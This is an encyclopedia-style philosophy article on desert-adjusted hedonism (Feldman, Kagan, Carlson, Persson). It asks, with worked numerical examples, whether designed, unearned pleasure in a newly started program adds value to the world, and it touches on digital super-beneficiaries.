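# Desert-adjusted hedonism and the value of unearned, designed pleasure

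## What it means to adjust pleasure for desert

Desert-adjusted hedonism is a family of ethical views about the value of pleasure. Plain hedonism holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, so the value of an experience depends only on how much pleasure or pain it contains. The desert-adjusted version still treats pleasure and pain as the things that matter, but makes their value depend also on desert, meaning what the being who feels them deserves. An evening's enjoyment may then add more value to the world if a kind person has it than if a cruel person does, even when both enjoy it equally. The American philosopher Fred Feldman gave the view its best-known form in 1995 with a theory called justicism, and much of the later discussion starts from it.

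That discussion mostly concerns people, who by adulthood have done many things that might make them deserve good or ill. A being that has done nothing is a harder case. Suppose an engineer builds a program that can feel pleasure, designs it to receive 100 units of pleasure as soon as it runs, and then starts it. The program has not helped or harmed anyone, made any effort or suffered any hardship, and its pleasure deprives nobody else of anything. The figure assumes that pleasure comes in measurable units, as philosophers in this debate commonly do to keep their examples clear. For the plain hedonist, this pleasure is worth 100, as it would be in any other recipient. The implications of a desert-adjusted view are less obvious, partly because people ordinarily conflate several ideas when they talk about deserving something.

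### Pleasure as a sensation and as an attitude

The word "pleasure" can refer to a feeling, such as the warmth of a bath on cold skin, or to an attitude, that of being pleased about something. The two often occur together, but a patient under local anaesthetic may feel nothing in her leg and still be pleased that the operation on it is going well. Her attitude has an object, the progress of the operation, and we can ask whether that object is a fitting thing to be pleased about. The warmth of the bath has no such object. The engineer could in principle give the program either a steady pleasant feeling that isn't about anything or delight in some fact.

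Feldman has two theories that adjust pleasure for desert. His 1995 theory adjusts for what the recipient deserves, while his 2004 theory adjusts for whether the thing enjoyed deserves to be enjoyed. The two are easy to confuse, and a program could rate well under one and badly under the other.

### Who deserves what, and why

A being deserves something because of some fact about it, called the desert basis. If a student deserves a high grade because she did excellent work, her excellent work is the desert basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* distinguishes desert from entitlement, which depends on the rules of some institution. In its example, a rich and vicious grandson inherits his grandfather's whole fortune under a valid will, while a poor and kind grandchild gets nothing. The grandson is legally entitled to the money but does not deserve it. Similarly, if the program's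 maker had signed a binding contract to supply it with 100 units of pleasure, the program would be entitled to them whether or not it deserved them.

Joel Feinberg, whose 1970 work on justice and desert shaped the modern discussion, saw no conceptual barrier to things other than persons deserving something. People naturally say, for example, that a beautiful old city deserves to be preserved. This example is of limited help here, since nobody supposes that a city deserves to be happy. A program that feels pleasure is a stronger candidate for deserving happiness, because it can at least receive it.

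People deserve many things, including grades, wages and apologies, but theories that adjust the value of the world for desert usually count only the level of welfare people deserve. If a neighbour accidentally tears up some plants in a garden, the owner may deserve an apology. But if she cares about neither the garden nor the neighbour, receiving one would not make her life better, and on most desert-adjusted theories it would not make the world better either. This restriction lets philosophers treat desert as a number. A being's desert level is the amount of pleasure or pain it deserves, and it may be positive, zero or negative.

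Most of the difficulty lies in the desert basis. Feinberg held that it must be a fact about the deserver. This condition is weak, because it can be a fact about an innocent man that punishing him would have good consequences, and he does not deserve punishment because of it. Other philosophers, including John Rawls and James Rachels, have required that the deserver be responsible for the basis, a condition that a being with no history could hardly meet. Feldman objected that diners who fall ill after a restaurant serves them spoiled food deserve compensation, though they were in no way responsible for their illness. Owen McLeod added the case of a child with a painful disease, who deserves his parents' care and sympathy. Such cases make it hard to maintain that a being can deserve only what it has earned. But they do not show that the program deserves its pleasure, because in each case the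 deserver deserves a remedy or relief for something bad that has happened to it, and nothing bad has happened to the program.

### Good for the recipient and good for the world

Value for the recipient is how much something adds to the welfare of the being that has it. Value of the world is how good the world is overall, whoever benefits. A hedonist who only adds up welfare rarely needs this distinction, because on that view the value of the world is the sum of everyone's welfare. If desert also matters, a pleasure's value for the recipient can differ from the value it adds to the world.

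Suppose that Smith and Jones each deserve 25 units of welfare. In one world each receives 25, and in another Smith receives 50 and Jones nothing. The total is 50 in both. A desert-adjusted theory can accept that Smith is better off in the unequal world and still rank the equal world higher, because there each has what he deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that 10 units of welfare improve anyone's life by 10 units, but who receives them can affect how good the world is.

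Feldman's 1995 theory adjusts the value of the world. It does not imply that a wicked man's pleasures are less intense than they seem to him, or that his life goes worse for him than he thinks. Likewise, the program's 100 units remain 100 units of good for the program, whatever it deserves. Someone who objects that built-in bliss "isn't worth much" might mean that it is a poor life for the being that has it, or that the world is hardly better for containing it. Justicism could support only the objection about the world, and arguments about artificial bliss that shift from one objection to the other will go wrong.

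### The objection from justice

Philosophers introduced desert into the theory of value to repair utilitarianism. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) argued that the utilitarian doctrine that the right act is the one producing the most pleasure rests on two claims: that whatever produces the most good is right, and that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Someone who finds the doctrine unjust can therefore challenge either its account of right action or its account of what is good.

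Ross rejected both, and his best-known argument about desert concerns the good. In *The Right and the Good* he asked his readers to imagine two states of the universe with equal totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the second the reverse is true. Ross thought that very few people would hesitate to call the first much better. A hedonist cannot agree, because the totals of pleasure and pain are the same. Adding virtue to the list of goods does not help, because the totals of virtue are also the same and the worlds differ only in who has the pleasure.

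Ross concluded that justice, by which he meant happiness in proportion to virtue, is a good alongside virtue, knowledge and pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* notes that he sometimes classed justice as a duty instead. His comparison gives strong reason to think that the pattern of happiness matters, but it doesn't settle how much the pattern matters against the amount of happiness. Everyone in the two worlds is also virtuous or vicious rather than neutral, so a reader can share Ross's verdict and have no view about the program.

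Forty years later, Rawls made a related complaint, that utilitarians consider the sum of satisfactions but not how they are distributed. Arrhenius points out in *Desert as Fit* that a utilitarian has a duty to move from an equal distribution to an unequal one if this would increase total well-being even slightly. Rawls's complaint differs somewhat from Ross's because it applies even when everyone is equally deserving. One could also meet it without mentioning desert, for instance by giving extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Arrhenius finds Feldman's approach appealing partly because a desert component might make such devices unnecessary.

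In his introduction to the reprint of his 1995 essay *Adjusting utility for justice*, Feldman (1997) combines the two worries in a deliberately stark example. He divides the world into the Haves and the Have Nots. The Haves have always enjoyed great pleasure from goods that they never worked for but stole from the Have Nots, whom they treat cruelly. The Have Nots have struggled and suffered all their lives, yet they remain decent even to the people who rob them. Some extra goods now become available, and they would yield the same amount of pleasure in either group. A utilitarian who counts only that pleasure has no reason to prefer giving them to the Have Nots.

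Feldman's reply kept the utilitarian account of right action but revised the account of the good. Plain hedonism sets the value of an episode of pleasure equal to the amount of pleasure received. Feldman's theory, justicism, makes that value a function of both the amount the recipient receives and the amount the recipient deserves, and he offered six principles to describe the function. Under justicism, the extra goods produce more value if they go to the Have Nots, so a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by the value of their outcomes, can recommend giving them the goods.

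For the program, *p* is 100, so its value depends on *d* and on how the function uses *d*. Arrhenius lists some of the factors that Feldman took to determine a desert level: moral worthiness, rights and legitimate claims, past conscientious efforts, and having had too much or too little pleasure in the past. A program in its first moment has no past, so at least the factors that depend on the past contribute nothing to its desert level.

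Adjusting pleasure for desert raises the question of whether the result is still hedonism. Ross added justice to pleasure as a separate good. Feldman instead let desert change what the pleasure is worth, so that the basic bearer of value is a compound of the pleasure someone receives and the pleasure they deserve. Thomas Hurka thinks this compound leads to the wrong attitudes. If a deserved pain is purely good, then the proper response to a just punishment is unmixed pleasure. Hurka finds it more plausible that satisfaction at seeing justice done should mix with sorrow at the suffering. Arrhenius does not regard this objection as decisive, because Feldman can say that the pain is bad for the person who suffers it even where it is good for the world, so sorrow on that person's behalf is appropriate. This seems a fair answer, though it works only if the defender of justicism clearly distinguishes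 value for the recipient from value of the world.

The choice between the two structures also affects how to describe a discount on the program's pleasure. If desert adjusts the pleasure itself, the 100 units are worth less, whereas if justice is a separate good, they could keep their full value as pleasure while the world loses something because the pleasure doesn't match desert.

### Unearned pleasure and undeserved pleasure

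John Stuart Mill reported the common opinion that it is unjust for a person to obtain a good "which he does not deserve". This may mean only that nothing about him gives him a claim to the good, or it may mean that he deserves not to have it. The program's case depends on the difference between these two readings.

Suppose a woman finds a banknote on an empty beach, has no hope of tracing its owner, and buys dinner with it. She has done nothing to deserve the dinner, but few people would think it bad that she enjoys it. A thief who buys dinner with the proceeds of a burglary has also done nothing to deserve it, but the burglary counts against his having it. If Mill's phrase covers the woman, then common opinion condemns all good luck, which is hard to believe. It is more charitable to read the phrase as applying only to people like the thief.

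Pleasure is unearned if the recipient did nothing to earn it, even if the recipient deserves it on some other basis. It is undeserved if it conflicts with what the recipient deserves. The case of the sick diners shows why earning and deserving should be treated separately.

| Who has the pleasure | Earned it? | Deserves it? | Deserves not to have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker enjoying a holiday after a hard year | Yes | Yes | No |
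| A poisoned diner enjoying what her compensation buys | No | Yes | No |
| The finder of a banknote | No | No | No |
| A thief enjoying his loot | No | No | Yes |

The program's pleasure is unearned. It seems at first to rank with the finder's, though it would rank higher, with the diner's, if a being could deserve some happiness merely by existing. It is much harder to see how it could rank with the thief's.

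Feldman's Haves never worked for their goods. They stole them, they are cruel to the people they stole from, and they have already had a great deal of pleasure. The example is persuasive partly because it combines so many reasons to think the Haves deserve less pleasure, but this also means it cannot show how much any one reason matters. The program shares only the lack of work. Testing whether that alone reduces the value of pleasure would require a Have who stole nothing and treats everyone well. Opinion about such a person is likely to be much less settled.

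Ross's view of pleasure depends on the same distinction. He came to hold that only innocent pleasure is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains innocent pleasure as pleasure that is not undeserved and that the person does not take in cruelty, lust or the misfortunes of others. Pleasure can be "not undeserved" without being deserved, so on that reading the finder's dinner passes Ross's test. So does the program's bliss, as long as the engineer has not built the program to delight in something like cruelty.

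Having a desert level of zero, or neutral desert, may differ from having no desert level at all. A student whose work is mediocre deserves a C, which is neither a reward nor a penalty, and an A would be more than she deserves. Someone who never enrolled in the course deserves no grade, so there is no deserved grade for an A to exceed. Similarly, a person might deserve a neutral level of welfare, neither happy nor unhappy, or there might be no truth about what level that person deserves. The program's 100 units exceed its desert by 100 if it deserves exactly zero, but they don't exceed its desert if there is no truth about what it deserves.

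### Minds built for pleasure

Philosophers could have raised all this about a newborn child, or about an adult who gains lasting bliss by a lucky accident, but it is more pressing for artificial minds because so much pleasure could be at stake. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) introduce the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They propose it as a more respectful name for Robert Nozick's utility monster, a creature that gains so much from any sacrifice that utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give way to it.

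Shulman and Bostrom describe nine routes by which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries, and two of them concern pleasure directly. The first removes limits on how often pleasure occurs. Hunger regulates how much humans enjoy food, and boredom and tolerance dull repeated pleasures. An engineer could leave those mechanisms out of a digital mind. The other route, which Shulman and Bostrom call more speculative, raises the intensity of pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much per second. Natural selection may therefore have produced pains more intense than any pleasure. A designed mind need not have that imbalance, and its pleasures might be at least as intense as the worst pain humans can suffer.

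"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" distinguishes super-beneficiaries, who get more well-being than humans from the same resources, from super-patients, whose interests count for more because their moral status is higher than a human's. Desert is a further factor, because two beings with equal moral status and an equal capacity for pleasure might still deserve different amounts of pleasure.

Shulman and Bostrom assume without argument that a suitably built AI could be conscious. From this they conclude that if such minds existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them all resources, even if humans went extinct as a result. They themselves favour a compromise in which humans keep a share. In arguing for the moral weight of super-beneficiaries, they don't consider whether unearned pleasure might count for less. The word "desert" occurs once in the paper, without discussion, in a remark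 about communities that favour their own members over outsiders with "objectively equally great desert and moral status". They suggest that a digital mind could begin life with perfect moral motivation, but they list its virtue among the things that might make its life go well, not as a reason it would deserve pleasure.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual that gains more than any human, yet count the number of digital minds among the ways to produce one. A billion minds with modest pleasures would collectively outweigh humanity without any of them being a super-beneficiary. The example of the program with 100 units leaves out the effect of numbers because the program is a single recipient.

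No one knows whether any such program will exist, but at least one AI company is now planning for the possibility. In April 2025 Anthropic announced research on the welfare of its own models, while acknowledging that scientists do not agree on whether present or future systems could be conscious.

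## Desert as a multiplier on pleasure

The simplest way to combine the pleasure a being receives, *p*, with the pleasure it deserves, *d*, is to multiply each unit of *p* by a factor set by *d*. If a being's factor is 1, its 100 units of pleasure add 100 to the value of the world, and if its factor is one half, they add 50. The innocent program's pleasure counts at least in full, because the program has done nothing that could bring its factor below 1. The multiplier view has problems with how to distribute pleasure and how much of it anyone should have.

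### Feldman's six principles

Feldman expressed his theory in prose and graphs rather than an equation, as Skarsaune observes in *Deservingness Transfers*. Its six central principles, which Arrhenius lists, describe how each kind of desert level affects the value of pleasure and of pain.

| Recipient's desert | Effect on the goodness of pleasure | Effect on the badness of pain |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Enhances it | Enhances it |
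| Negative | Mitigates it | Mitigates it |
| Neutral | Neither | Neither |

In the column for pain, positive desert makes things worse. This may look odd, but the idea is familiar, since a migraine seems a worse thing to happen to a kind person than to a cruel one.

One factor per recipient is enough to satisfy all six principles. Suppose the factor is 1.5 for a being with positive desert, 1 for neutral desert and 0.3 for negative desert. Then 100 units of pleasure are worth 150, 100 and 30. If we count 100 units of pain as −100, the same factors give −150, −100 and −30, so the pain is worst in the being that deserves pleasure. In Feldman's example of the Haves and the Have Nots, extra goods that would give either group 10 units of pleasure would be worth 3 if they went to the cruel Haves and 15 if they went to the Have Nots.

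But the principles do not require multiplication. A theory could instead add 50 to the value of any deserving person's pleasure and subtract 50 from the value of her pain. Skow (2011), in *How to adjust utility for desert*, complains of an "embarrassment of riches" because qualitative ideas about desert are easy to find, but too many quantitative functions fit them. He defends one function, but Skarsaune notes that it is meant only for cases where welfare and desert are both positive, so it does not cover a program that deserves zero.

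Feldman's figures are not always consistent with his principles. He assigned a value of −49 to the life of someone who deserves 100 units of pleasure and receives one, although positive desert is supposed to make that unit worth more than it would otherwise be. In *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, Persson (1997) distinguishes a "Merit-idea", which concerns how much the recipient deserves, from a "Fit-idea", which concerns how closely receipt matches desert. The multiplier view develops the Merit-idea.

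The principle about neutral desert and pleasure matters most for the program. If the program's desert level is zero, this principle makes its 100 units of pleasure worth exactly 100, as they would be for a plain hedonist. The principle about positive desert does not establish this on its own. Arrhenius states the positive-desert principle precisely: if *p* > 0 and *d*₁ > *d*₂ ≥ 0, then IV(*p*, *d*₁) > IV(*p*, *d*₂), where IV is the intrinsic value of a life with pleasure *p* and desert level *d*. Setting *d*₂ to zero shows that 100 units of pleasure add more value in any deserving being than in the program, but not how much they add in the program. A harsher theory could satisfy the same formula by setting the value of pleasure at *p* times *d*, which would make the program's pleasure worth nothing because its desert level is zero.

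The neutral principle is therefore the substantive claim that pleasure is good unless something about the recipient counts against it. The case of young children is good support for this claim. On the harsher theory, when a baby with neutral desert enjoys her bath, her pleasure adds nothing to the value of the world, which is hard to accept. Malcai and Segev (2024), in *The Imperialism of Desert*, find it very compelling that there is a reason to promote the wellbeing of babies, although they presume that desert does not apply to babies at all.

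On the multiplier view, it matters little whether a being deserves zero or has no desert level, because its pleasure keeps its ordinary value in both cases. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* holds that only morally responsible beings can have positive or negative desert. If that is right and the program is not morally responsible, its 100 units of pleasure are worth 100 either way. They could be worth more only if a new being can have positive desert.

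### Kagan's culpability multiplier

Feldman's principles don't specify how large the enhancement or mitigation is. Kagan's Lindley Lecture, *The Geometry of Desert* (2005), gives illustrative figures, starting from a case about scarce medicine. A factory explosion has injured two workers, Amos and Boris, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If they are in equal pain and the drug would help them equally, it seems right to flip a coin. But suppose Boris caused the explosion through his own fault, perhaps by forgetting to turn off a sparking mechanism, and Amos was blameless. Most people would then prefer to help Amos.

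Kagan calls the idea behind this preference "fault forfeits first", a phrase he takes from Feinberg. The idea is modest, since it is compatible with thinking that Boris should get a second dose if there is one. Kagan makes it more precise in two ways. First, fault comes in degrees, so if a third worker, Catherine, caused the explosion deliberately, she goes behind Boris, who was merely negligent. Second, the size of the benefit matters, because it would be strange to give a slightly less culpable person a trivial benefit when the same resources could do far more for someone else.

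A discount rate captures both refinements. Benefits to blameless people count in full, while benefits to culpable people count for less the greater their fault. Kagan's discount is 20% for someone slightly culpable and 70% for someone highly vicious. In one of his examples, we can give 10 units of well-being to Larry, whose discount is 20%, or 15 to Tom, whose discount is 40%. Larry's benefit counts as 8 and Tom's as 9, so it is better to help Tom even though he is more culpable.

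Kagan then restates the discounts as culpability multipliers of 1 for the blameless, 0.8 for the slightly culpable and 0.3 for the significantly vicious. He does this partly because some people may want a multiplier below zero, and a discount of more than 100% sounds paradoxical.

Those Kagan calls moderates and retributivists disagree about whether multipliers can be negative. Moderates believe that nobody deserves to suffer, however vicious. They accept that Catherine should get painkiller only after the others, but if there is enough for everyone, they think it cannot be better to leave her in pain. Their multipliers are therefore positive or zero, and where the multiplier is zero, helping someone makes things neither better nor worse from the standpoint of desert. Retributivists believe that a sufficiently vicious person can deserve to suffer. They need negative multipliers, which make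 that person's pleasure bad and his suffering good.

Feldman's word "mitigates" does not settle this dispute, because mitigation might reduce a pleasure's value only to zero or make it negative. Hurka, whom Arrhenius quotes, takes Feldman's theory to imply that undeserved pleasure is simply evil, which would put Feldman with the retributivists.

Kagan's figures can apply to programs that receive the same 100 units but differ in conduct. The culpable ones have run long enough to do wrong. The saint's multiplier is an illustrative addition.

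| Who receives 100 units of pleasure | Multiplier | Value added to the world |
|---|---|---|
| An innocent, newly started program | 1 | 100 |
| A slightly culpable program | 0.8 | 80 |
| A very vicious program | 0.3 | 30 |
| A program vicious enough to deserve suffering, if retributivists are right | −0.3 | −30 |
| A saint | 1.5 | 150 |

All five recipients get 100 units of good for themselves. Following Feldman, the last column treats the adjusted figure as the whole value that their pleasure adds to the world. Kagan uses his multipliers to measure only value from the standpoint of desert, and Skarsaune points out that for Kagan welfare also has independent value. If the two kinds of value carried equal weight per unit, the fourth program's bliss would be worth 70 overall, with 100 for the welfare and −30 for the desert. Even a retributivist could then think that this bliss makes the world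 better. The innocent program's bliss would be worth 200, but only because the new scale adds the two kinds of value together.

On either method of counting, only vice makes pleasure worth less than its amount. The program is innocent, so its multiplier isn't lowered by its lack of effort, its lack of a past, or the fact that an engineer arranged its pleasure in advance. The view therefore doesn't support the objection that unearned pleasure is worth less than its amount. It does support the weaker objection that the world gains more from a saint's deserved bliss than from the same amount of unearned bliss in the program.

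Even that ranking depends on letting multipliers rise above 1. Kagan first assumes that they cannot, and only later suggests that particularly virtuous people might have higher ones. If 1 is the maximum, the saint's 100 units are worth 100 and the program ties with her. It seems strange that a lifetime of kindness should count for no more than never having had the chance to do wrong. Feldman's principle about positive desert avoids this result because it makes a deserving being's pleasure worth more than a neutral being's.

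### Dividing a fixed amount of pleasure

A theory meant to answer the objection from justice should at least give acceptable results about who gets what. Carlson (1997), in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert*, argues that Feldman's theory violates two crucial requirements. The first, as Arrhenius states it, is that when the available pleasure equals the total that the recipients deserve, giving each person exactly what she deserves must be better than any other distribution. Carlson's reason is that any other distribution gives some people more than they deserve and others less, with no gain in total pleasure to justify it.

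The multiplier view fails this condition even in simple cases. Suppose that A deserves 8 units of pleasure, B deserves 2, and there are 10 units to share. A is more deserving, so A's pleasure has a multiplier of 1.8 and B's has a multiplier of 1.2. If each receives what he deserves, the value is 8 × 1.8 + 2 × 1.2, which is 16.8. If A receives everything, the value is 18. Every unit that moves from B to A adds 0.6, so on this view the best division leaves B with nothing.

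The problem remains with less extreme multipliers. As long as A's multiplier is higher than B's, each transfer to A is an improvement, even if A deserves 5.1 units and B deserves 4.9. Malcai and Segev raise this problem for what they call prioritarian desert, the view that the reason to promote someone's wellbeing grows with how deserving she is. If there are only two people in the world and one is slightly more deserving, the view implies that the more deserving person should get all the available resources.

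The improvement continues even after B has no pleasure left to lose. If A had 110 units of pleasure and B had 100 units of pain, the net total would still be 10, but the value would be 78. On the multiplier view, this distribution would still be better than the one in which both get what they deserve, even though B deserves pleasure.

A defender might reply that once A has far more than B, B deserves the next unit more. Malcai and Segev answer that this abandons the view, on which a person's multiplier depends on his moral record, regardless of how much he already has. If B's claim grows stronger because A has too much, value depends on how much people have relative to what they deserve, not on their moral records alone.

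We can also combine the multiplier with priority for those who are worse off, as Richard Arneson's theory does. In his theory, the moral value of a gain depends on its size, on how badly off the recipient would otherwise be, and on how far the recipient deserves it. To illustrate the effect on A and B, we can multiply the square root of each person's pleasure instead of the pleasure itself, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. With a multiplier of 2 for A and 1 for B, giving A 8 units and B 2 yields about 7.07, while giving A all 10 yields about 6.32. The best division is now the deserved one, although other cases would need their own multipliers.

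With a multiplier of 1, the square root also reduces the value of the program's 100 units of bliss to 10, although the program has done nothing wrong. This discount doesn't depend on whether the pleasure is earned, and a saint's 100 units would be discounted similarly. But it means that vice is no longer the only thing that makes pleasure worth less than its amount. The square root is also the kind of device that Arrhenius hoped desert would make unnecessary.

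A different repair could draw on Peter Vallentyne's distinction between absolute and marginal desert, which Carlson discusses in a note. Absolute desert is the highest level of welfare that someone fully deserves, while marginal desert concerns a particular increase in welfare. Vallentyne finds it natural to suppose that a person who deserves 5 units deserves the first more strongly than the fifth. In a simple version, each unit counts as 1.5 up to the amount a person deserves and as 1 after that. Giving A 8 units and B 2 is then worth 15, while giving A everything is worth 14. The innocent program deserves zero, so all its units count as 1 and its bliss is still worth 100.

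Carlson argues that this proposal cannot meet his requirements as long as it keeps Feldman's two principles about neutral desert, which Vallentyne accepts. It fails the second requirement, which Arrhenius formulates as the condition that, among people who deserve the same amount, an equal distribution of a given total must be better than an unequal one. Suppose that an engineer can divide 100 units of pleasure between two innocent programs, each with a desert level of zero. The value is 100 whether each receives 50 or one receives everything. It is also 100 if one has 200 units of pleasure and the other has 100 units of pain. The neutral principles force these ties whatever factors the theory assigns to deserving or vicious beings.

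A theory that satisfies Carlson's requirements must therefore give up the principle that protects the program's bliss from a discount. Persson accepts this consequence and says the neutral principles will have to "go by the board". A defender of the multiplier view could instead question whether the second requirement applies to beings with no positive or negative desert. Giving one innocent program everything and the other nothing does seem unfair, but the unfairness might lie in the inequality itself or in neglect of the worse-off program, and a theory of desert need not account for every kind of unfairness.

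This defence would not work for Feldman's own theory, which has a similar problem with people who deserve a great deal. Suppose two people each deserve 100 units and there are 100 to share. Feldman valued receiving the full 100 at 200 and receiving nothing at −50, so giving everything to one person is worth 150. Carlson reads Feldman's graph as valuing 50 units at about 60, which makes the equal division worth about 120. Vallentyne reads the same graph as valuing them at 75, which makes the two distributions tie, so the equal division is not better on either reading.

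### Pleasure without a limit

The multiplier view also places no limit on how much pleasure it is good for someone to have. With a fixed multiplier of 1, each unit of the innocent program's pleasure adds one unit of value to the world, whether the program has 1,000 units or a million. Further unearned pleasure never counts for less or makes the world worse.

A discount slows this growth but doesn't stop it. If the very vicious program has 1,000 units of pleasure, its multiplier of 0.3 makes them worth 300, three times as much as the innocent program's 100. Malcai and Segev argue that with unlimited resources, the best possible world would be one in which even the most evil person had infinite utility. This follows for moderates who keep every multiplier above zero, but a retributivist can avoid the conclusion by giving the most evil person a negative multiplier.

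For the same reason, adjusting for desert does little to keep resources from going to super-beneficiaries. Suppose a resource yields 1 unit of pleasure if it goes to the saint and 10 if it goes to an innocent program. With her multiplier of 1.5, the saint's pleasure adds 1.5 to the value of the world, while the program's adds 10. Giving her the resource would be better only if her multiplier exceeded 10.

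This is less clearly a fault for the innocent than for the vicious. Someone might reasonably think that no amount of joy is too much for a creature that has harmed nobody. Kagan's case against multipliers begins with Dorian, a man vicious enough to deserve suffering. If Dorian's multiplier is −0.3, 100 units of suffering make things better by 30, and 1,000 units make them better by 300. Kagan thinks that even retributivists will reject this, because although Dorian may deserve to suffer, at some point he has suffered enough, and any further suffering makes things worse.

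A multiplier cannot express this limit, because it sets how much each unit counts, not how many units someone should have. Kagan concludes that value from the standpoint of desert must peak at the amount a person deserves and fall on both sides. A single multiplier per person cannot produce this peak, since a positive one makes more welfare always better and a negative one makes it always worse. If Dorian deserves a limited amount of suffering, relieving him is good while he suffers more than he deserves and bad once he suffers less.

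A related difficulty arises when someone receives no pleasure. Arrhenius remarks that if the value of a life were its hedonic value multiplied by its desert value, a life with zero pleasure would always be worth zero. Kagan's multipliers have the same feature, so a saint who receives no pleasure adds 0 to the value of the world, the same as a program that nobody has started. Feldman assigns a value of −50 when a person deserves 100 units and gets none, which no multiplier can produce from zero pleasure. His figure seems closer to the truth because it treats the lack of a deserved good as bad in itself.

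These objections don't yet show that the program could have too much pleasure. The argument about Dorian applies only to retributivists, since moderates never use negative multipliers, and the argument about receiving nothing applies only to beings that deserve something. Kagan needs a further claim, which he makes more tentatively. He is "inclined to believe (perhaps somewhat cynically)" that people who deserve happiness deserve a particular level of it, and that having more is less than ideal. He acknowledges that others would reject this for someone sufficiently virtuous, whose extra welfare might simply stop adding value. If Kagan is right, and if the same holds for a being that deserves neither pleasure nor pain, then even the program's first unit of pleasure is more than it deserves.

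## Desert as an amount of pleasure that can be exceeded

On a fit view, a being deserves a certain amount of pleasure or pain, and the value of what it receives depends on how closely that matches the deserved amount. Any pleasure beyond that amount is surplus pleasure. The multiplier view gave no reason to discount the innocent program's bliss, because only wrongdoing could lower its multiplier. On a fit view, even an innocent being can have too much pleasure. If the program deserves zero, all 100 units of its pleasure are surplus.

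Some philosophers who accept a fit view think that pleasure beyond what a person deserves still makes the world better, though by less than deserved pleasure would. Others think that enough of this surplus makes the world worse.

### Two ideas in Feldman's figures

Feldman's six principles suggest that desert acts as a multiplier, but some of the values he gave to imagined lives make sense only on a fit view. The figures below come from different parts of his work.

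| Pleasure deserved | Pleasure received | Feldman's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 | 1 | −49 |
| 100 | 0 | −50 |

A multiplier of 2 would produce the values for people who get exactly what they deserve, but it could not produce −49.

Persson's ideas of merit and fit conflict in the case of the two people who each receive one unit of pleasure. On merit, which Feldman's principles follow, the unit should be worth more in the person who deserves 100. On fit, her greater desert makes things worse, because she has received almost nothing of what she deserves. Carlson suggests reading Feldman more charitably, as meaning that positive desert enhances a pleasure only when the person gets roughly the amount she deserves. This removes the contradiction, but it does so by making the principle about merit depend on fit.

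Feldman had reason to want a negative figure, because it avoids what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Parfit had shown that if we simply add up welfare, then for any population of ten billion very happy people, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. If each member of the larger population deserves 100 units and receives one, Feldman's figure gives each life a negative value, so adding more of them makes the world worse. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* tentatively adopts this solution.

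This solution relies on people getting less than they deserve. A program that deserves zero units of pleasure and receives one gets more than it deserves, so the case of the person worth −49 gives no reason to think that the program's life makes the world worse. To discount the program's pleasure, a defender of fit must also count getting more than one deserves as a kind of misfit.

Persson accepts neither merit nor fit, nor a combination of them, partly because he thinks justice involves comparing people with one another. But he convinced Carlson that fit was more reasonable than merit, and Carlson built a theory on fit.

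### Surplus that still adds value

Carlson's theory, which Arrhenius restates, has one formula for people who receive at least what they deserve and another for people who receive less. With *p* for the pleasure received and *d* for the desert level, the value of a life is:

- *d* + (*p* − *d*)ᵏ if *p* is at least *d*, where k is between 0 and 1
- *d* − (*d* − *p*)ᵐ if *p* is less than *d*, where m is greater than 1

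The deserved amount of pleasure counts in full. The formula shrinks any surplus by raising it to the power k, which is below 1, and makes a shortfall count for more than its size by using an exponent m above 1. If k is 0.5, the surplus contributes only its square root, and 100 units of pleasure have the following values.

| Desert level | Surplus | Value of 100 units of pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
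| 50 | 50 | about 57 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| −50 | 150 | about −38 |

On Carlson's formula, the innocent program's bliss is worth a tenth of what it would be worth to a plain hedonist. Taking the square root of all pleasure, to give priority to the worse off, also reduced the value of the program's bliss to 10, but it reduced the value of a saint's pleasure too. Carlson's formula discounts only pleasure beyond what the recipient deserves, so 100 units keep their full value for a saint who deserves them.

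Its size depends heavily on k. If k is 0.9, the program's 100 units are worth about 63, and if k is 0.1, they are worth less than 2. Carlson's conditions allow any of these values, so someone who accepts his theory could think that unearned bliss is nearly as good as deserved bliss or that it is hardly worth having.

The formula gives much better results than a multiplier when there is a fixed amount of pleasure to divide. Suppose again that A deserves 8 units, B deserves 2, and there are 10 to share. If each gets what he deserves, the total value is 10. If A gets everything, his life is worth 8 plus the square root of 2, or about 9.4. With m set at 2, B's life is worth 2 minus 4, or −2, and the total falls to about 7.4, so taking from B to benefit A no longer increases the total.

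Under the formula, pleasure is also worth more when innocent recipients share it. Two programs with neutral desert and 50 units each are together worth about 14, while one program with all 100 units is worth 10. The same pleasure spread over 100 such programs, one unit each, would be worth 100, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. Carlson regards this last feature as a technical flaw and suggests replacing a difference of exactly 1 with a slightly larger number, such as 1.1. He also restricts his theory to whole units. Otherwise, half a unit of surplus would count as about 0.7.

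If m is 1.5, an innocent program with 100 units of pain has a life worth −1,000, while one with 100 units of pleasure has a life worth only 10. An engineer who accepted these figures would need to be almost certain that a program would enjoy itself rather than suffer before starting it.

Persson objects that no value of the exponent m seems right. A large m assigns negative value to the lives of people who get a good part of what they deserve. If m is 2, for example, someone who deserves 10 units and receives 6 has a life worth −6. But if m is close to 1, giving one of two equally deserving people 10 units and the other nothing is about as good as giving each of them 4.5, which seems too tolerant of inequality. An intermediate m would reduce both problems but eliminate neither.

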